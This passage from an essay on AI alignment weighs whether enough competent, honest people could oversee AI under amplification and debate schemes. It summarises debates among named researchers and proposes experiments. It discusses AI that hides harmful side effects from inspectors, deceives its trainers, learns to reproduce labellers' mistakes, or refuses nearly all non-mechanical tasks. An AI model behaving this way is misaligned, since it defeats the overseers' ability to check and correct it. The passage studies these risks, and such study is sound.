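If the bar lies between ordinary and exceptional people, a developer can solve much of the problem by recruiting. People who discussed amplification online disagreed about whether the bar lies there, using Fermat's last theorem as an example. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem. One participant doubted that a tree of copies of someone with average mathematical ability could prove it if each copy worked for an hour. Another replied that a developer doesn't have to use an average person and could pick someone excellent and train them. Christiano has argued that some people might become arbitrarily competent in such a tree even if others couldn't.

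The sceptic answered that even Euclid would probably get stuck, because in some areas of modern mathematics reading the definitions alone would take longer than the few hours each copy has. The sceptic also thought the difference between average and exceptional people is small in absolute terms, so a fundamental barrier is unlikely to fall between them. On that view, either most people could do a given task in a large enough tree or nobody could, so choosing better people would make little difference.

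Evidence from science supports both sides. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that output rises steeply with ability but sees no sharp cut-off just below the best scientists. A group ten times as large, with slightly less ability, can still do such work, though it may need more time and evidence. But he also says that some people can't learn a field at all, because they forget its skills faster than they learn them. In an amplification tree, the equivalent would be a copy running out of time before it had absorbed enough to help.

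An investigator could test whether exceptional people are needed by giving average and exceptional people the same problems, then adding helpers and rounds of work. If both groups kept improving, the average group might just need more helpers and rounds. If the average group levelled off while the exceptional group kept improving, the developer would have good reason to search for exceptional people. If both levelled off well short of the answer, the developer would have to find a better method or give each person more time.

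### The danger of large questions and the loss from small ones

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argues that neither large nor small inputs to an overseer are safe, a problem that could defeat able people as well as average ones. Large inputs might corrupt the overseer, and the AI would then learn from her corrupted judgment, while small ones deprive her of the context she needs to understand what people want.

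When he tries to be corrigible himself, he builds a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for a response that respects the user's values and leaves the user in control. He can't fully explain how he does any of this, so he doubts that an overseer who saw only fragments could do it.

The AI could try to learn these things from other people once it became more capable. But Dai thinks the same problem would arise, because large questions might corrupt those people too, and their answers to small questions would leave out much of what they know.

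William Saunders's reply distinguishes between an AI that never tries to take control away from the user and one skilled enough to keep the user in control, which requires predicting what its actions will do. He thought very small inputs might make the first possible, but not the second. Larger inputs could allow more skill but might let in bad intentions. He wasn't sure that any size in between would allow enough skill while keeping bad intentions out.

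Saunders also suggested that a research team could train overseers to spot ambiguous requests, much as with his overseer's manual. Dai objected that overseers who followed such instructions in tiny steps would be "human transistors", and that the team might as well write a computer program. Christiano answered that such a program might work but be far too slow to use, and that amplification could train a faster AI to reach the same answers. He added that people who see only small inputs can still do much more than hand-written rules can.

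Christiano conceded that a small core of reasoning would not reliably detect ambiguity. He hopes to find a core that never works against the user and that understands people better as amplification adds copies and data. Dai replied that until the system learned to understand people, it would either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or often do things its user would hate.

Christiano called the objection "reasonable but not decisive". His 2018 contest for criticisms of his approach, *Prize for probable problems*, awarded $5,000 to Dai's post and the surrounding discussion, and $3,000 to a comment by Eric Langlois on why combining overseers into a group that is hard to mislead is probably harder than it looks.

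Christiano's hope depends on good intentions surviving when a task is split into small pieces, even if common sense doesn't. To test this, an investigator could give trained people ambiguous requests, some whole and some in fragments, and count how often they misunderstand a request and how often they split it in a way that takes control away from the user by preventing objections. If fragments increased only the misunderstandings, that would support Christiano, but if they increased both mistakes, that would support Dai.

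Dai doubted that small experiments could settle the question, because clear results might appear only after a lot of amplification. Christiano expected that, if his approach succeeded, researchers could resolve all the significant uncertainties before anyone built very powerful AI. But he also saw a significant risk that they would have to fall back on a messier version of the scheme, which would be much harder to assess in advance. A developer using that version might have to choose overseers without knowing whether anyone could do the job.

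### Teaching a quality that nobody can define

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that people can't train an AI to be corrigible by labelling examples, because nobody yet understands what corrigibility is. The labellers will mark some examples wrongly, and a capable AI will learn to predict what they approve of, mistakes included, instead of learning what they meant to teach. A more capable AI will predict their mistakes more accurately. The results will look right to the people who check them, because the mistakes come from not knowing what to ask for.

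If Wentworth is right, the share of people who could do this part of the job is zero, and neither recruiting nor majority votes would raise it, because everyone has the same confusion. But a good explanation of corrigibility could raise the share quickly if ordinary people could learn to apply it. Wentworth's argument applies much less to work that people can check almost perfectly, such as mathematical proofs and some programs, so the same person might be competent to judge proofs but not corrigibility.

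Christiano thinks the job may be easier than this. He compares training a corrigible AI to breeding docile animals, and suspects that people could already breed docile superhumans with fairly basic methods. Breeders don't need a definition of docility, because they can see which animals bite. The comparison holds only if an AI's failures are as easy to see, and Wentworth denies that they are.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic for a different reason. He thinks corrigibility, or willingness to let others correct you, is probably simpler than the whole of human values, but that it is an unnatural way for a capable mind to think. So labelled examples might fail to teach it even if every label were right.

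Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, agrees with Wentworth that nobody would get a perfectly corrigible AI on the first attempt. But he thinks a partly corrigible AI might behave well enough in conditions similar to its training for people to test it and fix its faults, perhaps with its help. He says they mainly disagree about whether repeated testing can fix such an AI. Wentworth thinks it can't, because the testers would miss the same faults as the labellers, so a developer effectively has to get the hardest parts right the first time.

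Researchers could study a smaller version of this problem using a quality that they understand but the labellers don't. They would train a series of increasingly capable models on the labellers' verdicts and let the labellers test and retrain each one. Harms's view would become more plausible if the labellers gradually found their own mistakes, while Wentworth's would gain support if more capable models reproduced those mistakes more faithfully and the labellers grew more satisfied.

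### When a procedure or an AI does most of the work

The dispute over how many people could oversee AI well would matter less if overseers didn't need much judgment. Christiano thought that amplification might run on a written procedure. A working procedure that gave good results no matter who followed it would be strong evidence that the share of good overseers hardly matters. The developer would still need to find people with good judgment if the results depended on who followed it.

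Christiano also hopes that AI can do much of the checking. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a program that solves the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and confirm that it works, but it is much harder to confirm that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send secret radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person wouldn't have hidden behavior like that. But if the imitation is only good enough to fool human inspectors, it could do anything harmful that they would miss. Yudkowsky also thinks that imitating a person closely enough would take an AI powerful enough to deceive the people training it.

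Christiano wants an amplified overseer to find hidden side effects, rather than relying on perfect imitation. This overseer would be more capable than the AI under review and able to look into its reasoning. Other methods would look for situations in which the AI might fail badly. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone showed that either of these was impossible.

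Yudkowsky also said what would change his mind. For example, he would become more interested if imperfect imitations reliably kept the good qualities of the people they imitated, and if a group of them could do important work while still understanding it. Researchers could test part of this by planting side effects in programs and checking whether overseers with AI help still find them when the AI hiding them is about as capable as the one helping.

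### Whether a small pool is enough

Irving and Askell take no position on whether most people could judge debates well, and argue that researchers will have to find out through experiments with people. A commenter on the OpenAI debate report agreed, but thought that a small set of able judges would be enough to use debate eventually. Irving and Askell differ mainly in allowing that training might require tens of thousands of people. A small set of judges would look sufficient if a model learned to reproduce good verdicts from only a few thousand examples. If it needed millions to stop making important mistakes, the developer would need many more people or much more of each person's time.

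Judging by the earlier headcounts, a few dozen people could handle the workload in some versions of the job. They could also share difficult cases, train one another and spend longer on each question than a large workforce could.

But a very small pool would make mistakes harder to catch. Seven overseers couldn't fill even one panel of nine judges. With 67 overseers, the developer could fill seven such panels, but people who had all passed the same tests and studied the same manual would probably share some blind spots. There might also be nobody outside the pool competent to review its work. The developer could still test the overseers on questions with known answers, but on other questions it would largely have to trust them.

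Dishonest overseers pose a different risk. Suppose one in every 100 people who pass screening is dishonest. A pool of 100 would then have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one dishonest person, compared with 7 per cent for a pool of seven. But one dishonest person would make about a seventh of the judgments in the smaller pool and only a hundredth in the larger one. A developer could reduce this influence by having several people judge each important question, which is easier with a larger pool.

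Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano and Shulman "reasonably aligned" and to trust them with enormous power, expecting them to give it back. One commenter on his post objected that there are no agreed criteria for judging whether someone deserves such trust. Another warned that if developers chose people for the views they expressed, people with other aims would learn to express the same views. Tests of reasoning wouldn't solve this, because a dishonest person can reason well.

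Even an honest pool could represent a narrow range of values. If a tenth of adults held some moral view and overseers were a random sample of adults, a pool of seven would have a 48 per cent chance of including nobody who held it. For a pool of 67, the chance would be less than one in 1,000. But overseers would not be a random sample, and if most came from one profession or movement, even the larger pool could leave out common views.

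How much the number of overseers matters depends on the questions they judge. Seven people could probably find the faulty step in a proof as fairly as 7,000 could, but they would be much less suited to deciding how an AI should weigh one person's freedom against another's safety. A corrigible AI could leave more of these choices to its users, but the overseers would still decide what counted as a harmful request or misleading advice.

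A developer with a small pool of skilled overseers could therefore use them mainly for questions of fact and logic, and ask a much larger and more varied group about values. Some questions involve both, such as whether a medical treatment is worth its risks. The skilled overseers could work out the risks, and the larger group could say which ones people would accept. This would work only if the overseers could explain the facts clearly without steering the answer, which the developer would need to test.
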